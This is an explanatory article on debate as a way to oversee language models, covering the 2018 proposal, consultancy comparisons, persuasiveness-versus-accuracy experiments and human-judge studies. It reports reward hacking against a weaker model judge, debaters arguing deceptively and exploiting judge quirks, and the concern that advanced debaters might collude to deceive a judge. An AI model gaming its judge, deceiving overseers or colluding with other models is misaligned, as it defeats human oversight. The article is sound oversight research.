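# Persuasiveness and truthfulness of language model debaters in debate-based oversight

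## How debate is used to oversee language models

Debate is a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks an answer, and the debater who argued for it earns a reward. Researchers hope that competition between the models will bring out the facts and objections the judge needs to choose correctly. They classify debate as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. "Debate" also refers to a technique in which several models discuss a question to improve a joint answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) distinguish this technique from debate as oversight because it has no judge to convince.

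Such a method is needed because of how developers train language models. A large language model (LLM) produces text using billions of numerical weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes those weights. One kind, supervised fine-tuning, gives the model example texts to imitate. In another, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people or from a second model that has learned to predict what people approve of. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model acts as the judge and scores the answers.

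Training a model on ratings works only as well as the rater can tell good answers from bad ones. Few people can grade a solution to a graduate-level physics problem, and checking a long literature review takes more time than most supervisors have. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Model judges have the same weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it for the approval of a weaker model. The judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. This is usually called reward hacking.

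### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) begins by sorting tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and a model can learn these by imitation. A person cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In still harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the person to see. A second model could point out a flaw, but it might be mistaken, and someone would then have to point out that mistake, and so on. The paper proposes running this exchange as a game between two models, with a person judging the result.

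In their example, a judge is choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Bob's opening would have forgotten about the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's reply would not have known about the faster service. Neither debater has to list every consideration, such as the beaches or the Alaskan summer. Each attacks the weakest point in the other's case, and the debate follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments.

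Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, gives a reason to think that one path can be enough. The judge *H* is a fast procedure that reads a statement and returns true or false. Alone, the judge can settle only the questions *q* that *H*(*q*) gets right. If a model supplies a solution *x* for the judge to check, the judge can settle any question of the form "is there an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) is true?", written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). These are the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check even when they are hard to find. If an opponent can reply with *y*, the first debater wins only with an *x* that survives every possible reply: ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further exchange adds another layer to the formula. Irving and colleagues show that perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE if the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with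 the size of the question. PSPACE, believed to be much larger than NP, is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

In one example, Alice tells the judge how many primes there are below some enormous number, a count the judge could never carry out. She must also state how many lie below the halfway point, which commits her to a figure for each half. If her total is false, the figure for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. They keep halving the disputed range until it contains a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. Alice's best strategy is to give the true count, since Bob then has no winning reply.

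Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistake on the last small step, but human judges have prejudices and limited patience. For real debates, the proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone). A developer would then need debates only during training, because the finished model would have learned that false answers lose and could answer without a debate. They write that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

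Their own experiment used images rather than language. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true label while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the opposing players picked the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time.

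### One debate, step by step

A transcript in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) shows how debate works with language models. Two copies of the same model are assigned different answers to the question of why the family in a science fiction story is travelling together. One copy defends the answer that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other defends the answer that they see a chance to make money.

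Each copy writes an opening speech without seeing the other's. The one defending the missionary answer quotes a character named Reba, who expects to have built up "a good-sized community". The one defending the money answer quotes the grandfather, who boasts of having made a hundred million dollars. Each copy then reads the other's opening and writes a reply. The first objects that the grandfather was airing a personal grievance, which is no evidence of the family's purpose. The second objects that Reba was talking about having children, which is no evidence of a mission. The judge reads all four speeches, names a winner and states a confidence between 50% and 100%.

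The judge's confidence in an answer is also the reward for the debater defending it. A judge who ends 70% sure of the missionary answer gives 0.7 to the debater defending it and 0.3 to the opponent. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues obtain a similar split by asking the judge for eight separate verdicts, so a debater who wins six of them receives 0.75 and the opponent 0.25. If one debater gets *r*, the other gets 1 − *r*, so one can gain only if the other loses. No step requires anyone to know the right answer, which makes the procedure attractive for questions nobody can check, but also means that the judge's mistakes directly distort the reward.

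Debate formats vary between experiments. In the transcript above, the speeches are simultaneous. In an alternating debate, the second speaker sees what the first has just said and gets the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoid the alternating format because earlier work found that it can bias the judge towards the second speaker. However, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two formats and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. Michael and colleagues combine the formats, with simultaneous openings and alternating replies, and let the judge ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

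In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. Most experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so that one debater always argues for a falsehood and the experimenters can count how often the wrong answer wins. In a proposer-critic debate, one model gives and defends its own answer and another assesses or attacks it. Many experiments involve no training. Researchers instruct existing models to play the roles and measure what the judge does, which takes fewer resources than training and serves as a first check on whether training would be worthwhile.

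### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, a protocol that Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single model argues for one of the two answers, and the judge questions it before deciding. A coin flip determines which answer the consultant defends, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that a round contains the same amount of argument in both protocols.

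Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human approval (RLHF), where one model tries to satisfy one person who cannot check its work. Michael and colleagues call it a worst-case version because the consultant sets out to mislead whenever it is assigned the wrong answer. A model trained with RLHF may be right far more than half the time, and may mislead only as a side effect of seeking approval. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) extends the comparison to everyday use, holding that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

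Choosing the consultant's side by coin flip makes consultancy rather easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 when debate did beat it. They therefore added two comparisons. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. In direct question-answering, the judge answers without help, so debate helps the judge only if it improves on that result. Arnesen and colleagues added double consultancy, in which the judge reads two consultants, one arguing for each answer, and neither consultant sees the other's case. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy must come from rebuttal.

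### Good arguments, persuasive arguments and true conclusions

An argument is good to the extent that its evidence is accurate and supports its conclusion, and persuasive to the extent that the judge accepts it. Whether the conclusion is true depends on the world, not on what the debater says.

Suppose two models debate whether the water from a village well is safe to drink. One argues that it is, citing four laboratory tests from the past year that found no bacteria. The other argues that it is not, describing a child who drank from the well on Monday and had a fever by Tuesday. The story persuades the judge, who rules the water unsafe. The child actually caught flu at school, but the water does contain arsenic, which the laboratory never tested for. An experimenter who knew about the arsenic would therefore mark the judge correct, even though the judge was persuaded by the weaker argument.

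Persuasiveness is easier to measure than judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer, because it doesn't require an answer key. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) measures persuasiveness by counting how often the judge picks a debater's answer. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, each pair of debaters swaps sides, and the paper averages the results and converts them into Elo ratings, the skill scores used in chess. Neither persuasiveness nor judge accuracy measures the quality of the winning argument, and a judge can pick the correct answer without reasoning well. Training rewards debaters only for persuasiveness. This will improve the judge's answers if persuasive arguments mostly have true conclusions, but otherwise it will make models better at arguing for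 whatever answer they hold.

### A story that the judge cannot read

An experiment on debate needs questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. Most early experiments with language models take these questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test reading comprehension. Freelance writers read texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. One group of annotators then had 45 seconds per question to skim the text and answer, while another group had no time limit. The HARD subset consists of the 3,360 questions, out of 6,737, that most of the timed readers got wrong. The untimed readers also marked which wrong option was the most tempting.

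Debate experiments pit a tempting wrong answer against the correct one. The debaters can read the whole story and the judge cannot, a set-up called information asymmetry. Michael and colleagues used little-known science fiction so that general knowledge would not help, and their judges started 91% of debates with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, model judges who saw only the question and the two answers scored 48%, and human judges scored 60%. A model with the full text scored 92.5%. The gap between the scores with and without the text shows how much a debate could improve a judge's accuracy.

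Because the judge cannot read the story, debaters support their claims with quotations that can be checked against it. In Khan and colleagues' version, a debater marks each quotation, and a program searches the story for the same string of words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The program labels a match "verified" and anything else "unverified", and the judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Michael and colleagues allow 250 characters of quotation per turn, so a whole round reveals at most about 1.8% of an average story.

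The check shows that the quoted words are in the story, but not that they support the debater's claim. In one of Khan and colleagues' debates, the question was what a girl named Teena does in the opening chapters, and the false answer was that her friend Eddie teaches her about isotopes on a hike. The debater defending that answer quoted a real passage in which Eddie explains isotopes, but he does so at dinner, after the hike. The opposing debater pointed this out, and the judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence. A consultant could have used the same passage without an opponent to point out the error.

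Another advantage of stories is that a long one usually contains something for either side to quote. When Khan and colleagues tried debate on general-knowledge and reasoning questions, the model arguing for the false answer often conceded or admitted its errors, because its training had favoured honesty. This made the judge's task easy and revealed little about debate.

A limitation of these experiments is that the debaters are better informed than the judge but no more capable. Irving and colleagues had suggested substituting extra information for greater ability, as a way to test debate before models could outthink people. Later experiments try to use debaters that are more capable than the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues included mathematics, coding and logic problems, with weaker models as judges that saw everything the debaters saw. Carro and colleagues had debaters running on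 Claude Opus 4.5 argue before less capable models and before people with no expertise in the subject. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked of such tests, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In the story debates, that dimension is knowledge of a text, and software can check quotations from it. A dispute over how to wire a house depends on skill, so a verified quotation may settle very little.

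## Whether more persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth

Training by debate rewards only persuasiveness, so its value depends on whether judges are right more often when the debaters are more convincing. Khan and colleagues ran the best-known test of this. They built debaters of varying strength, ranked them by how often they won, and measured how often judges chose the correct answer with each. On questions about stories the judges could not read, accuracy rose with the skill of the debaters. With a lone consultant, accuracy fell as the consultant became more persuasive.

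The experiments ran between November 2023 and January 2024. The ranked debaters used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3, all several generations behind the models of late 2026. The accuracy figures therefore describe what 2023 models could do. The direction of the trend will stay relevant longer than those figures if it also holds for stronger models.

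### Making a debater more persuasive

Each debate lasted three rounds. Debaters made their case in the first, criticised the opponent's in the second and defended their own in the third. A debater could write at most 150 words per round and a consultant 300, so no transcript ran past 900 words. The limit kept debaters from winning simply by writing more. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments won more often with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, even when they were worse.

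The main way of strengthening a debater was best-of-N sampling. The debater writes N versions of its next speech (16, for example), and another model, the preference model, reads each version without access to the story. Each version is paired with a placeholder reply in which the opponent only asserts that its own answer is better. The preference model estimates how likely the debater's answer is to be right, and the version with the highest estimate goes into the transcript. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as both the preference model and the main judge, so the procedure favors speeches that the main judge finds convincing, and no one supplies the correct answer at any stage.

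In critique-and-refinement, a critic that can read the story writes several criticisms of a draft speech. A preference model selects the most helpful criticism, and the debater rewrites the speech in response. This improved debaters less than best-of-N did. Khan and colleagues suggest that writing a useful criticism is harder than recognising a good argument. GPT-4-Turbo gained nothing further from best-of-N beyond 16 samples.

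### Win rates and Elo ratings

Khan and colleagues created 20 debaters by combining four language models with different amounts of sampling and criticism. They entered them in a tournament on 291 questions, in which each debater faced four others of similar standing.

The basic measure of persuasiveness is the win rate:

ω₁ = (questions on which the judge picks debater 1's answer) / (all questions)

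The debaters then swap answers and argue every question again. Suppose debater 1 wins 70% of the questions before the swap and 40% after it. Its average win rate is 55%, which is more than half, so it counts as more persuasive than debater 2.

An Elo rating condenses a debater's results against several opponents into one number. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the expected average win rate of debater 1 is

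1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Debaters with equal ratings have a predicted win rate of 50% against each other. A program searches for the ratings whose predicted win rates are closest to the observed ones. Only the differences between ratings matter, so Khan and colleagues gave Claude 2.1 without any optimisation a rating of zero. In one match, GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-32 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-8 on 82% of questions, a gap of about 260 points. Weaker judges have more trouble telling a strong debater from a weak one. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same match, the win rate was 70%, a gap of less than 150 points.

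To bring truth into the picture, Khan and colleagues used the answer key to treat every debater as two players, one that always defends the correct answer and one that always defends the incorrect answer. Write *C*₁ for debater 1's rating on the correct side and *I*₂ for debater 2's rating on the incorrect side. The chance that the judge picks the correct answer when these two meet is

1 / (1 + 10^((*I*₂ − *C*₁)/400))

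In self-play, where a model debates a copy of itself, both ratings belong to the same model. Judge accuracy then depends only on the gap *C* − *I*, that model's truth advantage. A gap of 200 points gives an accuracy of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. A gap of 100 points gives about 64%, and no gap gives 50%.

The formula also shows how a debater can become more persuasive without making judges more accurate. Suppose a debater is rated 100 on the correct side and 0 on the incorrect side, so that judges of its self-play debates are right 64% of the time. If optimisation adds 150 points to both ratings, the debater beats its old self on about 69% of questions, but judge accuracy stays at 64% because the gap is still 100 points. If optimisation instead adds 100 points on the correct side and 150 on the incorrect side, the debater still beats its old self on about two-thirds of questions, but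 judge accuracy drops to 57%. Accuracy rises only if the correct side gains more than the incorrect side, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and judge accuracy rose closely in line with the debater's overall rating. The pattern held with GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although the weaker judges were less accurate throughout. Because the preference model had selected arguments to persuade GPT-4-Turbo, the results with the other two judges suggest that those arguments did not work only by exploiting GPT-4-Turbo's quirks.

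The strongest debaters, judged by people and by models, produced these accuracies:

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

By the formula above, 76% accuracy corresponds to a truth advantage of about 200 points, and 88% to about 350. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming repeated the comparison on a small computing budget and again found that debate outperformed consultancy. Fleming did not optimise the debaters for persuasiveness, so the result supports debate's advantage over consultancy but does not test the trend with debater skill.

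### Why better consultants made judges worse

Khan and colleagues applied the same sampling to consultants. The consultants won more often, as intended, and the judge's accuracy fell.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the judge accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is correct and 70% of the time when it is incorrect. The consultant defends each kind of answer half the time, so it wins 80% of its sessions. The judge is right in 90% of the sessions with a correct answer and 30% of those with an incorrect one, so its overall accuracy is 60%. Suppose that after optimisation, the judge accepts correct answers 95% of the time and incorrect ones 85% of the time. The consultant's win rate rises to 90%, while the judge's accuracy falls to 55%, the average of 95% and 15%.

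In this example, the consultant improves by 5 points when it is right and by 15 when it is wrong. Khan and colleagues found a similarly uneven gain. They suggest that training on human approval had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers but poor at arguing for incorrect ones, which left the incorrect side more room to improve. In their account, sampling many arguments let the models find deceptive ones that they would seldom have produced on a single try.

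Part of the decline is arithmetic. A consultant can win 90% of its sessions only if the judge accepts at least 80% of the incorrect answers, which limits judge accuracy to 60%. If the consultant always wins, the judge is right exactly half the time. Debate doesn't limit judge accuracy in this way, because one copy's win is the other copy's loss, so the average win rate in self-play stays at 50% however skilled the model becomes.

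How steeply accuracy falls also depends on how gullible the judge is. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study that introduced consultancy, praised the debate trend in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* but called this judge "way too exploitable" by consultants. When Arnesen and colleagues used a judge trained to be less agreeable, a consultant's skill made no clear difference to accuracy. The finding that persuasion does harm without an opponent therefore holds for credulous judges.

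### The human judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges through an annotation company and kept 21 after a week of training and a week of trials. They selected people who agreed with the other judges and wrote good explanations, and avoided selecting on accuracy because nobody would have the correct answers in real oversight. In the main test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Half of the protocols were static, so the judge read a finished transcript. In the others, the judge could question the debaters or the consultant between rounds.

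Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether or not they could ask questions. Their accuracy in debate was identical with and without questions, which surprised Khan and colleagues, who had expected judges to steer the debaters towards whatever they were unsure about.

The judges also stated their confidence in the answer they chose, from 55% to 95%. A well-calibrated judge is right on about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence. Khan and colleagues scored calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a judge who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Human judges scored better in debate than in consultancy, and their remaining error in debate was underconfidence, meaning they were right more often than they expected. When Khan and colleagues discarded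 static debate verdicts below 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. Pooling up to six judges and weighting their votes by confidence raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%.

Model judges lacked this caution. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident under every protocol. Sometimes merely swapping the order of the two answers reversed its verdict, yet its confidence stayed above 98%. This overconfidence matters for training because the judge's confidence may be used directly as the reward.

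Human judges' wrong verdicts support the idea that better debaters would help. Khan and colleagues read every transcript that ended in a wrong verdict. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater defending the correct answer chose poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, it did not answer its opponent properly. Inattentive judges contributed to 25% (a failure could have several causes). In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get an incorrect consultant to reveal the passage that contradicted it. More skill on the correct side would fix most of the failed debates, but making an incorrect consultant more skilful would only help it hide the evidence.

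People also judged two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 at best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-16. Averaged over the model judges, their ratings were 79 and −60, compared with 141 for GPT-4-Turbo, the debater in the main study. Human accuracy was lower with both weaker debaters, as the trend predicts. But it was nearly the same for the two of them, although their ratings differed by 139 points and the better one was only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. The smooth trend between persuasiveness and accuracy comes from model judges. The evidence for human judges is weaker because it covers only three debaters, tested on different sets of questions.

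Later human trials provide more evidence about debate itself than about the effect of debaters' skill. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, judges assessing claims about COVID-19 were 70.1% accurate with debate and 60.0% accurate with consultancy.

### From "persuasive" to "truthful"

The title of Khan and colleagues' paper states as a general rule that more persuasive models lead to more truthful answers. The experiment supports this rule under particular conditions, several of which favour the debater with the correct answer.

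Judges' accuracy depends much on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues tested this by running debates with quotations alone, with arguments alone and with both. Model judges did worst with arguments alone, because debaters defending incorrect answers could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and fell when the debaters' own arguments were added. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they make debates easier for people to read and because real uses would include them.

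Verified quotations offer a simple explanation for the trend. Stronger debaters used more of them, and longer ones. In a survey of 16 of the human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. If skill in these debates consists largely of finding the right passage, persuasive debaters will tend to be informative, since a story usually contains better passages for the correct answer. Rebuttal seems to have mattered less than the theory of debate suggests. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate as debates went on.

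Even the quotation check needed adjustment before it worked. With Khan and colleagues' early instructions, the model judge weighted verified and unverified quotations equally. They rewrote the instructions until the judge penalised unverified quotations. They also capped the length of speeches and had the judge read each debate twice, with the positions reversed the second time. Each change removed a way of winning that didn't depend on being right. Stronger pressure to win would push a debater towards others that nobody has noticed yet.

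The hidden text, which forces the judge to depend on the debaters, is another favourable condition. Khan and colleagues first tried questions on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. With GPT-4 in all three roles, debate scored below simpler ways of using a single model on nine of ten standard benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. On very hard science questions, the debaters did not know enough to build a convincing case. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did no better with GPT-4 debaters than alone. These trials did not vary the debaters' skill, so they do not show whether greater persuasiveness would have helped. Kenton and colleagues later varied it across a wider set of tasks and found that stronger debaters raised accuracy, but by less than in the story experiments.

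Every debate also offered exactly two answers, one of them correct. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all the untimed readers had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. A developer using debate on questions that nobody can answer could not be sure that either answer was correct. If both were wrong, better arguing could not lead the judge to the truth, and the judge would reward whichever answer was easier to defend. In the same talk, Michael described the choice between two wrong answers as underexplored. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) raises the related concerns that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true, and that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of competing.

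The debaters had also learned to be honest before the experiment, and models defending an incorrect answer often conceded even when instructed not to. If the incorrect side always conceded, accuracy would be 100%, but the protocol would still be useless against a model that was mistaken or willing to deceive. Khan and colleagues therefore tuned their instructions to raise Elo ratings, ignoring accuracy. When they gave the incorrect debater tips on deception, accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted its answer was wrong.

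A model's weakness at lying can substantially distort such comparisons. In an earlier study, Michael and colleagues found judges about equally accurate with AI debaters (78%) and AI consultants (80%), partly because the consultants argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges had less need of an opposing debater. The same weakness may explain some of the truth advantage in Khan and colleagues' tournament, but honesty training alone does not easily explain why the advantage grew. Best-of-N was applied to both sides of every debate and should have weeded out weak arguments for incorrect answers, as it did in consultancy. The correct side still gained more in debate, which is the paper's best evidence that having an opponent makes persuasiveness favor the truth.

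Apart from a small fine-tuning trial, Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by sampling rather than training. Best-of-16 sampling can only choose among speeches the model was already fairly likely to write. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection thousands of times and changes the model after each step, so it can find strategies the original model would almost never have tried. These might include better ways of presenting evidence as well as ways of exploiting the judge. In the sampling experiments, mild pressure to please the judge did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy was higher when the preference model matched the judge than when Khan and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual fine-tuning. Training experiments are needed to find out how far that pressure can rise before more persuasive debaters stop making judges more accurate.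 Arnesen and colleagues ran one and found that judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, again on stories whose text was hidden from the judge.

### An objection to the abstract

When the authors posted a summary of the paper online in 2024, a reader replied that the work was good but the original abstract overstated it. The reader objected to the claim that debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions" because it didn't mention that the questions were about QuALITY stories, or that the debaters knew more than the judges but were similar in ability. The reader argued that hiding a passage from the judge assumes future AI systems will differ from their supervisors in knowledge and not in intelligence, which is far from certain. The reader thought a more natural test would give physics questions to a weaker judge and measure whether debate beats letting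 that judge solve the problem alone. The reader suspected that such tests had failed because, of the models then available, GPT-3.5 was too weak to follow a debate and GPT-4 was too close to the debaters in ability for debate to show much effect.

Dan Valentine, one of the paper's authors, accepted most of this and promised to qualify the abstract. The paper now begins its statement of results with "On the QuALITY comprehension task", although the conference's publication page still shows the old wording. Valentine agreed that a judge needed to be roughly as capable as GPT-4, and confirmed that the team had tested its main result, that accuracy rises with Elo rating, only on QuALITY. He did not consider the failures on other tasks strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on those tasks and had done no training.

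Valentine also proposed a test of debate for when a model clearly better than GPT-4 existed. Researchers could have the newer model debate before a GPT-4 judge, with nothing hidden from the judge, on tasks where the newer model alone did much better than GPT-4. If the debates did not improve the judge's answers, Valentine would think less of the method. Valentine also expected that people who knew their judge was a language model might find strange strategies that broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy, because language models were far easier to manipulate than people.

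Researchers have since used much stronger models in debates without hidden text, with mixed results. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% but did not consistently help weaker model judges. On code and logic problems, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

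## What domain knowledge adds to a debater's arguments

A debater helps a judge by supplying something the judge would not have worked out alone. It may hold evidence the judge cannot see, such as the text of a story. It may have knowledge or tools the judge lacks, such as training in chemistry or a program that runs code. Or it may reason better than the judge about material both can see.

A debater may have hidden evidence, domain knowledge or better reasoning than the judge, and these advantages lead to arguments that differ in how easily the judge can check them. A debater with hidden evidence can quote it, and a judge who knows the quotation is genuine needs only ordinary reading ability to use it. An expert debater can state a fact or report a test result, but a judge without the same training may have to take it on trust. A debater that reasons better can identify the line where a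 proof fails, or an input that makes a program give the wrong output, and the judge can check that claim if they can follow it.

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides about work at New York University and Anthropic, Bowman wants debaters to have "some information or skill advantage" and judges to be able to check their evidence. Stories meet both demands easily. As a harder test, Bowman proposed GPQA, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions written by people with doctoral-level training. Other specialists in the same subfield can answer them, but scientists from other fields struggle even with a search engine and tens of minutes. Many answers depend on working knowledge that people rarely write down, so a debater has no passage to quote. GPT-4 with web search answered 39% of the questions at the time, and Bowman concluded that full debates on them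 would have to wait for better models.

### Evidence the judge cannot see

People debated QuALITY stories before language models did, with discouraging early results. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument ran to at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the full story. Depending on the round, they saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts, or the story with the excerpts and both arguments. The excerpts improved accuracy but the arguments did not, and workers were most accurate when they saw the excerpts without the arguments.

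The writers had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also chose the better half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per judgment. The judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly without arguments, 72.8% after reading the opening arguments, and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. Weak writing is an unlikely explanation, since two annotators rated the quality of a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

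Michael and colleagues did not give judges access to the story, and each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score. Most of the 19 participants had experience in competitive debating. Judges reached 84% accuracy when two people debated and 74% when they questioned a single human consultant.

These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has the text and a selection of relevant excerpts. Michael and colleagues asked whether a second debater helps a judge who can learn about the text only from people trying to win. An opponent can help that judge even if it adds nothing for a judge who has the text. Michael and colleagues did not test quotations without arguments, so their result doesn't show that the debaters' reasoning added anything to the passages they chose. Khan and colleagues did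 test quotations without arguments, and model judges were most accurate with the quotations alone.

Michael and colleagues also measured how efficiently judges gained knowledge of the story. If a judge initially gives the correct answer a probability *p*₀ and finally gives it *p*, the judge gains log₂(*p*/*p*₀) bits. A judge who moves from 50% to certainty in the correct answer gains one bit. A judge who becomes confident in the wrong answer loses many bits, so the average can stay near zero even when most verdicts are right.

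| Who argued | Judge accuracy | New quotation per round, in characters (limit 500) | Share of quoted text already used | Bits per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 84% | 362 | 3% | 0.09 |
| One human consultant | 74% | 402 | 2% | 0.01 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 78% | 127 | 35% | 0.00 |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 80% | 169 | 26% | 0.01 |

Human consultants quoted more than human debaters but conveyed far less, so the amount of evidence cannot explain the advantage of debate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent could have refuted it but did not. A consultant's claims are not tested this way, so the consultant has to rely on quotations, which may be chosen to mislead. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the false answer.

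The GPT-4 rows show that access to knowledge is not enough to argue well. GPT-4 had the complete story, yet it quoted less than half as much new text as the human debaters did and often repeated itself. Judges also gave it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters. Even skilled people omitted useful evidence. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the correct answer did not present an important passage when it was needed.

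The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy has a *p*-value of 0.04, and the comparison was not tightly controlled. The team started collecting debates in February 2023 but did not devise consultancy until June, and the mix of participants changed in between.

### Knowledge supplied by retrieval

A debater can also look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's instructions before the model writes. In *R-Debater*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for competitive debating. Its collection contains 1,000 debates from Chinese-language tournaments. Each speech is labeled with the type of reasoning it contains, such as an appeal to expert opinion or an argument from consequences, and with how well the speaker used it.

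To write a speech, R-Debater first restates the opponent's claims as simple logical relations and looks for contradictions or unsupported steps. It then retrieves speeches from similar debates, keeps the well-reasoned ones and drafts a reply. Another component sends the draft back for revision unless it sticks to the assigned side, addresses the topic and uses a suitable form of reasoning. In a debate on whether society should encourage young employees to challenge workplace culture, the opponent argued that questioning existing systems causes disorder. R-Debater objected that this treats constructive questioning as disruption, and cited a technology company that had improved after asking its employees for feedback.

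Li and colleagues asked 20 members of a university debating association to compare speeches from four systems. The members chose R-Debater's speeches 76.32% of the time. Agent4Debate, which divides the work among specialised agents, was chosen 15.79% of the time, and a model without retrieval 7.89%. Nobody chose the system that pasted retrieved material into the instructions. The percentages match 29, 6 and 3 choices out of 38, so the sample may have been small.

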